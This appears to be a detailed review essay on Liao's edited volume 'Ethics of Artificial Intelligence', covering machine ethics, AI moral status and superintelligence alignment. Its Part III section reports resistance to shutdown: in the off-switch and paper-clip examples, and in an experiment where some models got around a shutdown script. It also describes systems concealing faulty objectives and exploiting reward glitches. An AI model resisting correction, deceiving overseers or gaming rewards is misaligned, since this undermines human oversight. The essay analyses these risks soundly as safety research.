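# Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, edited by S. Matthew Liao (Oxford University Press, 2020)

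## Where the book came from and what it contains

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of seventeen essays by thirty philosophers, computer scientists and other researchers. Its editor, S. Matthew Liao, is a philosopher who directs the Center for Bioethics at New York University (NYU). He also wrote the last chapter and an introduction of about forty pages. Oxford University Press published the hardback, which has about 540 pages, on 6 October 2020. The essays are in four parts. Part I is about giving machines a sense of ethics, Part II about existing and near-term technologies, Part III about superintelligence and its long-run effects, and Part IV about whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status.

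Several terms recur throughout the book. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values or intentions. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability across nearly all fields. Massaguer Gómez, in *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a Spanish review of the book, connects the two with a stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence built to make paper clips turns the whole world into them, including people. A utility function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the problem with the paper-clip maker is that its utility function depends only on the number of clips. Reinforcement learning is training a system by rewarding it for what it does. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines recognise and respond to moral considerations.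 It differs from the ethics of how people use machines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes AI systems as tools from AI systems as subjects with an ethics of their own. Something has moral status if its interests count morally in their own right.

### From the conference to the book

NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness and its Center for Bioethics hosted a conference called "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" on 14 and 15 October 2016. Liao organised it with the philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers, and he says in a note that the book "emerged in part" from that meeting. On the conference's web page, NYU's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers grouped their questions by how soon they would arise. Existing systems already raised questions of privacy and bias. Autonomous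 vehicles and weapons would soon raise questions of safety and responsibility, and human-level AI would one day raise the question of whether the systems had moral status.

NYU's printed programme already shows the outline of most of the book. The three speakers in the session "Building Morality into Machines", the software developer Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and the philosopher Peter Railton, all have chapters in Part I. Part II includes chapters by Peter Asaro on autonomous weapons and Kate Devlin on sex robots, who both spoke in a session on specific technologies. Part III draws on Bostrom's opening talk about governance and on a Saturday morning of talks about human values by Stuart Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wendell Wallach and Steve Petersen. Two of the three chapters in Part IV come from the session on moral status, where Liao, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara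 Garza spoke. Susan Schneider, who wrote the other, sat on the closing panel.

Thirteen of the seventeen chapters have at least one author who was on the conference programme. The exceptions are the chapters by Frances Kamm, by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, by Aaron James, and by Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn. All four are in the first half of the book, so every chapter on superintelligence and moral status has an author who was on the programme. Fourteen of the book's thirty contributors were on it. Kaufman (2021), in the Brazilian review *Resenha do livro Ethics of artificial intelligence, de Matthew Liao*, counts only twelve, but Kaufman's list of speakers leaves out Railton and Liao, who both gave talks.

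Several talks never became chapters. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, asked whether people should fear future AI systems, and Virginia Dignum spoke on moral decisions by autonomous systems. John Basl and Ronald Sandler proposed committees to protect AI systems that are subjects of research. Vasant Dhar's talk, on data from self-driving cars, was the most directly about privacy. Privacy was near the top of the organisers' list in 2016, but the book has no chapter on it.

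Some of the talks changed considerably in the four years before the book appeared. In the talk "Superintelligence as Superethical", Petersen argued that an ethical superintelligence was more likely than Bostrom allowed. Such a system would have to reason about its own final goals, and because software minds can copy themselves and swap memories, it would find no sharp line between its goals and those of others. Petersen's chapter, "Machines Learning Values", is instead about the obstacles to getting a machine to learn human values at all. Wallach's talk, subtitled "From Machine Ethics to Value Alignment", focused on what engineers lose when they drop the language of ethics. The chapter, written with Shannon Vallor, is subtitled "From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue". Other changes were smaller and came late. One bookseller's contents list for the book still gives Railton's and Devlin's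 chapters titles close to those of their 2016 talks.

The publisher's description of the contents as "original essays" needs some qualification. Two of the chapters on superintelligence in Part III had circulated as papers in 2016, so some of the thinking there was four years old when the book appeared in late 2020. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch had issued "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" under that title. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had set out the plan for what became chapter 10 in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They proposed to identify what is distinctive about the arrival of machine superintelligence and then work out which considerations therefore deserve extra weight in policy.

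### Liao's introduction

Liao sorts the ethical problems of AI by whether they arise because the technology works well or because it falls short. In Kaufman's account, the first group, "human vulnerabilities", covers the ways capable systems leave people exposed. Algorithms learn enough about users to steer their behaviour, and facial recognition makes surveillance cheap. Deepfakes show real people saying things they never said. Machines take over work they can do faster and more cheaply. The second group, the vulnerabilities of machine learning itself, contains bias and the difficulty of explaining how a model reached its result.

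The division is useful because better engineering might reduce the problems of machine learning but will probably increase the human ones. Bias fits this division awkwardly. Kaufman lists several sources of bias, including the developers' choice of variables and architecture, training data that do not represent the population, and data that accurately represent a prejudiced society. In the last case, the model has learned correctly from its data, so the bias is not a shortcoming of the technique.

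Symons (2025) observes in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Liao's introduction covers much more ground than the later chapters. For example, Liao discusses surveillance in the introduction, but Massaguer Gómez notes that no later chapter is about it.

### Part II: the near future

Part I covers whether machines can learn right from wrong, Part II has four chapters on technologies that already existed or seemed close at the time, and Part III covers how to keep a superintelligence safe.

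James, a philosopher, argues that the risk of mass unemployment from automation is large enough to prepare for, without claiming that it will happen, and proposes a basic income as a precaution. On this view, replacing human labour makes sense only if it improves people's lives.

Asaro defines autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and use force without meaningful human control. They might hit civilians, behave unpredictably or be hacked. But according to Massaguer Gómez, Asaro's main objection would apply even if those problems were fixed: a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so its decision to kill violates human dignity.

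O'Neil, a data scientist, and Gunn, a philosopher, offer a practical tool called the "ethical matrix", which they try out on case studies. It makes designers consider the interests of everyone an algorithm affects, especially the people whose lives it will change.

Devlin, a computer scientist, thinks that sex technology could give people more satisfying sex lives, including people who are now shut out by physical or psychological barriers. She proposes that designers stop building it in human form and take data security, privacy and consent seriously.

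### Part IV: consciousness and moral status

Schneider, a philosopher of mind, begins with the consequences of being wrong about machine consciousness. In *How to Catch an AI Zombie* (2020), Schneider proposes several tests to be used together. In philosophy, a "zombie" behaves as if it were conscious but experiences nothing. The AI Consciousness Test, which Schneider developed with Edwin Turner, puts increasingly demanding questions to a system in ordinary language. It assumes that some questions are easy for anyone who has had experiences and hard for anything that has not, according to a summary quoted in FQxI's *Susan Schneider's Artificial Consciousness Test Featured in Vox*. Another test, based on the integrated information theory of Giulio Tononi and others, checks whether a machine has a high level of "integrated information". In the Chip Test, which is a thought experiment for now,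 surgeons gradually replace a person's brain with microchips. If the person keeps reporting conscious experience, that is some reason to think machines could be conscious.

The Chip Test could show at most that chips of that kind can support consciousness, not that any particular AI system is conscious. The language test requires a system that has not picked up human talk about consciousness, which rules out a language model trained on most of the public internet. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2020) raises a more general objection to two of the tests, called the "audience problem". People want such tests because they suspect that a machine's architecture might produce the right behaviour without any experience, but anyone who suspects this should doubt a passing result for the same reason. The paper still describes the tests as progress, since theorists with other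 views of consciousness could use them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, ask how to design AI while questions like Schneider's stay open. They start from an argument they made in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, the two must differ in some relevant way. Some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any relevant way, so they would deserve about as much consideration as human beings do. The argument does not settle which differences are relevant (the capacity to suffer or to reason, for example) or which machines would have the relevant capacity. Schwitzgebel and Garza expect both matters to stay uncertain, perhaps even after such machines exist. They offered two design principles in a 2016 talk. In the chapter they propose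 four policies, only one of which comes from the talk, and present all four as guidelines that allow exceptions.

Two of the policies are precautionary. Under the Ethical Precautionary Principle, designers should not do anything that would be heinous under any reasonable moral theory with a substantial following among informed theorists. That rules out creating an AI whose life holds far more suffering than joy, even if some rights-based theory would permit it, and enslaving a rational AI for human pleasure, even if a utilitarian calculation favored it. Under the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, the one policy kept from the talk, designers should not create AIs when it is unclear whether they would deserve human-like consideration. Every choice about how to treat such an AI is bad, because people who grant it full rights might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel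 nothing, and people who refuse might be committing slavery or murder.

Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that this policy could prove quite restrictive, and it now looks very restrictive. Schwitzgebel's more recent book draft, *AI and Consciousness*, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Other prominent theorists, including Ned Block, think it is far off, if it is possible at all. If that disagreement lasts, AI development is heading into the excluded middle.

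Schwitzgebel and Garza propose the policies on self-respect and freedom in response to the temptation to build servants who are happy to die for us. Petersen had argued earlier that creating AI servants who enjoy serving is not wrong, provided their desires would survive good reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree, using the example of a talking cow that introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is offended when one of them orders salad. The cow has the mental capacities of a person but values its life less than a tasty meal, and they blame its creators for that. Under their Self-Respect Design Policy, an AI that merits human-grade consideration should therefore have a proper appreciation of its own worth.

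Schwitzgebel and Garza's hardest case is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to plunge joyfully towards the Sun on a three-day scientific mission that will destroy it. Self-respect does not settle the matter, because science might be worth dying for. They compare it with Second Probe, which ends up almost identical but had a childhood, met other ways of living and chose solar science as a career. They suggest that this history makes Second Probe's choice more fully its own. Under their Value-Openness Design Policy, designers should therefore give any AI that can reflect on its values as humans do an "appropriate" opportunity, over time, to explore and perhaps change them. What the policy requires depends heavily on the word "appropriate". Human children do not pick their starting values either, and Schwitzgebel and Garza do not say how much exploration is enough.

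This is hard to reconcile with the aim of value alignment in Part III. Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that an AI free to reject its makers' values would be less useful and more dangerous, and that it might be wise never to build AI sophisticated enough to deserve that freedom. Bradley and Saad (2025) focus on this conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They hold that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral concern.

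Liao's closing chapter presents a theory of which things have moral status and why. Kaufman lists the nine kinds of candidate that Liao considers, including rocks, works of art, animals, infants, future generations, the dead, extraterrestrials and artificial life forms. Liao's theory gives the same status to things with the same properties, so an AI that is alive, conscious or sentient has the status of other beings with those properties. An AI is a rightholder on a level with humans if it has the physical basis for moral agency. It might have that basis because it emulates a human brain, or because it was once a human whose brain was replaced bit by bit. A being can have the basis for moral agency before it can exercise it, so a theory of this type can include infants.

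AIs that hold rights would share human rights such as those to life, liberty and equal protection. They would also have some rights specific to their nature, such as a right to control how fast time passes for them. Symons mentions that Liao also considers circumstances in which an AI could have greater moral status than a human person.

All of this is conditional and implies nothing about the systems of 2020. Basl, the conference speaker, co-wrote a sceptical chapter about those systems, *AI As a Moral Right-Holder* (2020), which rests on the theory that only beings with interests or well-being can hold rights. It concludes that the systems had no rights because they had no well-being. Liao could accept that conclusion. The two positions would differ on a machine with the physical basis for moral agency but no evident well-being.

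## Value alignment and superintelligence: Russell, Taylor and Bostrom

Two of the five chapters in Part III, Petersen's on learning final values and Wallach and Vallor's criticism of value alignment, are closer to machine ethics. The other three are about what objective a very capable machine should have, how engineers could limit the damage if the objective is wrong, and how public policy should change if superintelligence is coming.

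### Russell: machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the chapter "Artificial Intelligence: A Binary Approach" (2020). Its abstract only outlines his argument that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, so machines should learn human preferences by observing human behaviour. Russell gives the detailed steps in his parallel papers.

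Russell criticizes what *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for Go, where everyone knows what winning is. In the real world, almost any stated objective leaves something out, and a more capable machine can do more harm by pursuing it. One example in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a social media algorithm whose objective is to get clicks. It can do this by matching posts to users' tastes, but also by changing the users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

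A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist correction. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off.

Russell calls the standard model "unary" because it judges a machine only by how well it achieves its own objective. In the "binary" alternative, the machine's objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain about what they are and uses human behaviour as evidence of them.

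Russell's approach builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from how they behave. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can infer that the owner values coffee. Russell sees two flaws in using this technique alone. The first is that a robot that adopts the owner's goals will try to get coffee for itself, so designers should give it the goal of helping the owner. The second is that watching is a slow way to learn. The robot would learn faster if the owner showed it where the spare coffee is and if it could ask what a button does. Russell and his colleagues therefore describe the situation as an "assistance game", in which human and robot receive the same payoff but only the human knows what produces it.

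*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, applies this to shutdown. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose, for example, the robot believes an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
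- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a faultless human, who allows the action only if it is good, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The robot does best by leaving the off-switch alone. The 2 points it gains over acting are the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the human's decision being informative, so the robot would have no such reason to preserve a switch that lightning might trip at random.

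#### Human error

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human in the illustration gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking good actions then lowers the average payoff by 9*e* and allowing bad ones lowers it by 2*e*, so the average payoff from deferring is 9 − 11*e*. That is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

The limit is much lower for a more confident machine. If the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99, deferring is better only when the human errs less than about 2% of the time. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) describes a similar case in which an AI assistant is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The possible loss is small compared with the possible gain, so booking without asking is the better choice if the error rate is above about 1.2%. Neth shows that such a case exists for any error rate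 above zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. They also model a person whose mistakes are mostly about unimportant things, which is more favourable to deference than a constant error rate. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

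Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting a human who knows something about that value, and the second is the loss the interruptions would cause if they were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise representing the machine's uncertainty accurately, though a reader might take the formula as a reason to maximize it. They find that a machine with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

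Neth replies that this brings back the original problem. Ignoring a mistaken human is sensible if the machine's prior (its starting beliefs about human preferences) is reasonable, but could be disastrous if it is not. Getting the prior right is presumably about as hard as writing down the right objective, which Russell's approach was supposed to avoid.

Russell also co-authored *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which shows that when human and machine each know something the other does not, the machine's best policy sometimes bypasses even a perfectly rational human. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, while the user knows which version is installed. If the assistant always asks first, the best expected payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older version without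 asking and asks only about code for the newer version, which could crash the computer, the expected payoff is 1.75. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less.

#### A machine that has finished learning

Yudkowsky objects that a machine's uncertainty about human preferences is only temporary. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paper clips in humanity's favourite colour. It has learned that human preferences about colour matter, but it is otherwise badly wrong about what people want. When people try to shut it down, it expects a better result from resisting, finding out the colour and then making the clips than from giving in.

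Russell gave several replies, quoted in the same article. He argued that a machine could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had initially given the truth a probability of zero, and that they should start with a weak prior that leaves many possibilities open. A small error would be tolerable, because a machine whose final objective was 0.1% off might still give people 99.9% of the possible benefit. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, so an uncertain machine would propose it and let people refuse, unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless.

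Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop deferring while still uncertain, once it expects that further evidence will not be worth collecting. It could foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He also expects any learning rule that people now know how to state to settle on something far from human values.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a machine could form a mistaken view of human preferences that no later evidence would correct. Russell's first reply works if designers can build a prior that includes the truth, but Neth's argument suggests they cannot assume this. Learning preferences from behaviour is difficult even without superintelligence. Russell points out that a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude that the person wanted to lose. People also disagree with one another, and their preferences change, possibly because of the machine.

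There is also a practical difficulty, because developers train current systems by adjusting huge numbers of internal parameters, and this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human preferences. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods. So the off-switch argument is best read as showing what a well-designed machine would have reason to do, rather than that today's training methods produce such a machine.

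### Taylor and colleagues: when the objective is wrong

Russell tries to avoid fixed objectives. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues also plan for the possibility that the objective is faulty in their 2016 report, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which has the same title as chapter 12. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that was among the first to work on the risks of superintelligence.

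Taylor and her co-authors see two main obstacles. One is specifying an objective that matches what the operators intend. The other is building systems that avoid serious side effects even when the objective does not quite match. Their example is a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with one that covers the planet in robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. Simple attempts to write "find a cure without doing anything drastic" as an objective tend to reward something unintended.

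Faulty objectives can become a bigger problem as systems become more capable. A program rewarded for its video game score may stop playing properly if it finds a glitch that produces enormous scores, and a more capable program is better at finding glitches. A system that can predict that its programmers would correct a faulty objective also has a reason to hide the fault.

Taylor and colleagues propose eight areas of research:

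- Inductive ambiguity identification: noticing when the training data leave the right answer open, and asking a person.
- Robust human imitation: copying people reliably, even on complex tasks.
- Informed oversight: helping an overseer to judge the system's work accurately.
- Generalizable environmental goals: pursuing results in the world rather than particular sensor readings.
- Conservative concepts: learning categories that leave out strange borderline cases.
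- Impact measures: penalising unnecessary side effects.
- Mild optimization: achieving a goal well enough without pushing for the maximum.
- Averting instrumental incentives: removing the default reasons to deceive people or compete for resources.

Informed oversight addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning with a human or machine overseer. The overseer rewards work that looks good, even when it isn't. Suppose a system writes software and the overseer scores it. Code that passes the overseer's tests but fails in rare cases earns the same reward as code that always works. A smarter overseer helps, but may still lack information the system has, such as which cases it left unhandled. Informed oversight therefore aims to train the system to give the overseer the information needed to score accurately. But the overseer must still be able to tell a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive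 one.

Mild optimization is meant to avoid the most extreme plans, which are often the ones that exploit errors in an objective. If the Parkinson's system has a slightly wrong measure of success, an ordinary good plan will probably still be acceptable, but the plan with the highest score may be the one with the robotic laboratories. Telling the system to stop at 95% of the maximum is not enough, because a drastic plan also reaches 95%, and the system might keep using resources to make more certain that it had reached that level. The system could instead choose at random from, say, the best tenth of the plans that a person might plausibly propose. This gives up some performance, and it is only as safe as the plans in that group.

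MIRI later shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. Researchers elsewhere are still working on several of the same problems and can now run experiments on capable models.

Resistance to shutdown, for example, falls under averting instrumental incentives, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

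Thorstad doubts that this is much evidence of catastrophic risk. The task was harmless, and after the instruction most of the remaining resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests the models were mainly trying to finish the assigned task under unclear instructions. Thorstad also questions the theory. Self-preservation helps with many single goals, but a system may have several, and a goal such as respecting human preferences could weigh against it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats resistance to shutdown as inevitable. It is less of a problem for Taylor and colleagues, who only need resistance to be likely enough to justify research on preventing it.

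### Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn: policy for people who disagree

Even a complete technical solution would leave open who uses it and who benefits. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) take up these questions in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They assume that superintelligence could arrive this century, without arguing that this is likely, and ask what would follow. They imagine cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including scientific research, and economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude faster than today's.

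Bostrom and colleagues consider how superintelligence should change people's policy priorities, without trying to settle whose politics are right. Let X be the weight someone thinks governments should now give to some aim, such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. Then f_Y(X) is the weight that the same person should give to the aim in those circumstances. For example, suppose one person gives equality 2 out of 10, another gives it 7, and f_Y adds 1. Their weights become 3 and 8, so they still disagree, but both have reason to give equality more weight.

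The name "vector field" comes from physics and mathematics, where it means a map with an arrow at every point. Here the points are political positions and the arrows show how each should shift. The function can be more complicated than addition, and might, for example, change which kinds of inequality matter. The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if every ideology needed its own answer, the function would be just a lookup table.

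They group the aims, or "desiderata", under four headings. Efficiency is about how large the benefits are, including avoiding disasters that would destroy them. Allocation is about who gets the benefits. Population includes questions about new digital beings, and process is about how decisions are made. Symons mentions some of the chapter's issues, such as the political representation of artificial beings, control over their replication, and what rich countries made vastly richer by AI would owe poorer ones.

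Symons suggests reading the chapter as "a kind of philosophical fable". Early modern philosophers used an imagined state of nature to think about government, and superintelligence can help us think about technology in a similar way. Ordinary economic growth also affects what rich countries owe poor ones, so the questions remain even if superintelligence never comes. This makes the chapter useful to sceptics, but it also raises a problem for the method. If ordinary growth supports the same conclusions, the special circumstances Y matter less to the argument than Bostrom and colleagues suppose.

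Y does seem to matter when developers race each other. The argument assumes that several developers want to be first to build superintelligence. Safety research takes effort, testing causes delays, and some methods of control use extra computing power or make the system perform worse. A developer that takes these precautions alone risks losing its lead to one that does not, so each has a reason to cut back on safety even if all of them would prefer a slower and safer race. With superintelligence, the result could be human extinction, which people of almost every political view want to avoid. Whatever weight people now give to international coordination, they should therefore give it more.

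The conclusion is less neutral about methods. Bostrom and colleagues suggest strengthening existing global institutions, but also consider favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. Someone whose main fear is concentrated power could accept every step of the racing argument and still reject that remedy. Speed also creates a conflict, because people alive today might gain much longer lives if superintelligence comes soon, but caution takes time. Bostrom and colleagues leave the balance to each person's values.

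## Machine ethics: can machines learn right from wrong?

The five chapters of Part I and two chapters of Part III are about machine ethics. In a top-down approach, people write moral rules or priorities into the machine. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns them from experience. Rules are easier to inspect, but somebody has to choose them, and they cannot cover every situation. A machine that learns can handle new situations better, but it may learn the wrong things.

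### Learning as children do

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) makes the book's main case for the bottom-up approach. He wants machines to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation reliably and respond to them appropriately. He doubts that a list of principles could achieve this, because philosophers still disagree about the fundamental principles. Even with an agreed rule against harming people, a machine would still have to work out what counts as harm in a particular case and how much harm a benefit can justify.

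Children acquire this kind of understanding with little explicit teaching. Railton compares it to learning a language. Many researchers once thought children hear too little speech to learn grammar without an innate language module. Railton thinks these researchers underestimated how much infants hear and how much structure a learner can find by constantly predicting what comes next and correcting its mistakes. Infants learn about people in the same way. By nine months they can work out someone's goal from their behaviour, and in their second year they try to help strangers who are failing at a task. Three- and four-year-olds object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

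Railton suggests giving machines curiosity and an initial willingness to trust and cooperate, which experience can then revise. Some trust has to come first, because an infant can't gather evidence that her senses are reliable without relying on them. Machines could learn by watching people and predicting what they will do next, or by working alongside them as apprentices. A self-driving car might learn when to push forward and when to give way in a crowded car park.

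Railton also thinks that adults' moral intuitions draw on their general understanding of people. His evidence comes from years of polling students on the trolley problem, a family of puzzles in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one other person.

| Case | How the five are saved | Students in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley onto a track with one worker | about 80% |
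| Loop | Divert it onto a loop, where one large worker's body stops it | about 80% |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which lures another worker onto it | 70–90% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge into its path | about 25% |
| Beckon | Beckon to a large man, who steps into its path | 30–40% |

One common explanation is that it is worse to use a person as a means than to kill as a side effect, but Loop also uses a person as a means. Another is that people recoil from using their own muscles to kill, but Beckon needs no force. Railton found that how much students would trust someone who intervened fits the pattern of judgments in all five cases. Most students said their trust in a roommate would not change if the roommate had intervened in Switch, Loop or Wave. After Footbridge, 70% to 80% would trust the roommate less, and the answers for Beckon were similar. Railton infers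 that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it.

He calls these polls only suggestive. Students who already think an act is wrong will presumably trust someone less for doing it, so their verdict may cause the loss of trust. About 75% of students oppose pushing the man, which is also consistent with this explanation.

Railton's most ambitious claim is that ethical sensitivity may be so closely connected to general intelligence that removing it from a machine would damage the rest of its intelligence. He points out that psychopaths tend to have poor impulse control and to be bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves. Manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community's trust, but Railton doubts that they could build a community as good at gaining knowledge as the one they exploit.

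Massaguer Gómez thinks learning from experience may work for limited AI but looks hard to apply to superintelligence. Cooperation benefits humans because no one can achieve much alone, but a superintelligence might not need people, or might cooperate only with copies of itself. Railton replies that humans would be more useful to it as partners than as servants, but this depends on their having something to offer. The argument is stronger for the partially intelligent systems people already use. According to Kiener in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton's later lectures focused on these systems.

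### Language models as a test

Language models are the closest thing so far to a test of Railton's proposal. They learn by predicting text, and Railton cites early models as evidence that a general learning method can find hidden structure in language. Symons suggests that developers are arguably already following Railton's advice, because training exposes a model to a vast record of how people respond to one another.

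That record includes people's vices, and Symons remarks that an AI that learns from the internet is likely to be vulgar and racist. Developers therefore make moral and political decisions when they select the material and adjust the training. Someone has to decide whether a model should learn about sex from pornography or about race from extremist forums, and the model cannot make that decision before it has learned anything.

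Symons takes Railton to mean that one becomes a moral agent by conforming to a community, and objects that mature moral judgment includes criticising one's community. The objection is a little unfair to Railton, who emphasises that small children resist unfair rules. But Railton also says that infants come to favour their own group, and he does not explain how a machine would learn to resist unfair rules without also learning favouritism.

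Some developers also use written principles. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a document in ordinary prose that describes the values and behaviour the company wants. This is some evidence against having machines learn ethics from experience alone. It also supports Railton's point about principles, because an instruction to avoid harm is useful only to a system that already understands a good deal about harm.

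Kaufman's more basic objection is that all five chapters in Part I treat AI systems as agents, when they are "mere" statistical models. Railton's proposal can survive much of this, because he asks only that machines detect and respond to the right features, not that they have feelings. He compares them to corporations, which can keep agreements without a unified consciousness. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) likewise say they call machines moral agents purely to organise findings in moral psychology. Kaufman's objection matters more for blame, because if a model is not a moral agent, the people who build and use it remain responsible for what it does, however well it has learned.

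### Comparing preferences with ethical priorities

Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable take a more top-down approach in chapter 4. According to Kaufman, they want to detect when a system departs from the ethical priorities of the community that uses it, which they consider particularly important for robot carers. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes the method, which represents a person's preferences as one conditional preference network, or CP-net, and the ethical priorities as another, then measures the distance between them.

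A CP-net consists of statements about what someone prefers when everything else stays the same. A preference about one thing can depend on another. Suppose a robot carer is ordering dinner for someone who prefers beef to lentils, and who wants red wine with beef but white wine with lentils. These statements put the four possible dinners in order:

1. beef with red wine
2. beef with white wine
3. lentils with white wine
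4. lentils with red wine

Suppose the ethical priorities put lentils above beef but don't affect the choice of wine. The ethical ranking is then lentils with white, lentils with red, beef with red, beef with white. A simple measure of distance is the number of pairs that the two lists rank in opposite order. Here it is four out of six, since the lists disagree whenever the main course differs. If that exceeds the permitted threshold, the robot can go down the person's list until it reaches a dinner close enough to the ethical ideal. Here, that is lentils with white wine.

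Real decisions have many more features, and even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 outcomes. An earlier paper by the same group, *Preferences and ethical principles in decision making*, therefore provides faster approximations of the distance. In its experiments, following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse as judged by the person's own preferences.

The method needs someone to supply the priorities, and if a community supplied prejudiced ones, the system would apply them accurately. Symons quotes the chapter as saying that it does not seek "to make normative judgments about what should be done".

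Machines can also learn priorities from people. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025) studied when people think it is acceptable to jump a queue. Several members of the team also contributed to chapters 3 and 4. A model with an explicit structure of preferences predicted people's judgments better than standard machine-learning methods. This is modest evidence that some built-in structure helps a machine to learn, at least for one simple rule.

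Stephen Wolfram proposes a general symbolic language, precise enough for computers to act on, in which people could write contracts and other parts of the law. He suggests the same language could eventually express the principles AI systems should follow.

### Self-driving cars and the people who refuse them

Frances Kamm, a philosopher known for her work on trolley problems, argues that they differ from the similar case of a self-driving car that must hit either five pedestrians or one. As Massaguer Gómez explains, no one makes a conscious decision at the critical moment in the car case. The programmers decided earlier, and according to Kaufman, Kamm holds them responsible for harm to pedestrians, drivers and passengers.

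The difference can affect what is permissible. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* adapts one of Kamm's cases, in which a vehicle is rushing a passenger to hospital and an innocent person is trapped in its path. The driver of a trolley would have to stop, even if the passenger then died, because driving on would be killing the trapped person, while stopping would only be letting the passenger die. A self-driving car has no human driver, so it is less clear who would be doing the killing.

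In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not simply carry over to self-driving cars. How it applies depends partly on whether the car counts as an agent, and on what people expect of those who put these cars on the road. Society may have to agree on new conventions to settle some of this. Woollard still thinks that trolley cases can help designers notice which features matter.

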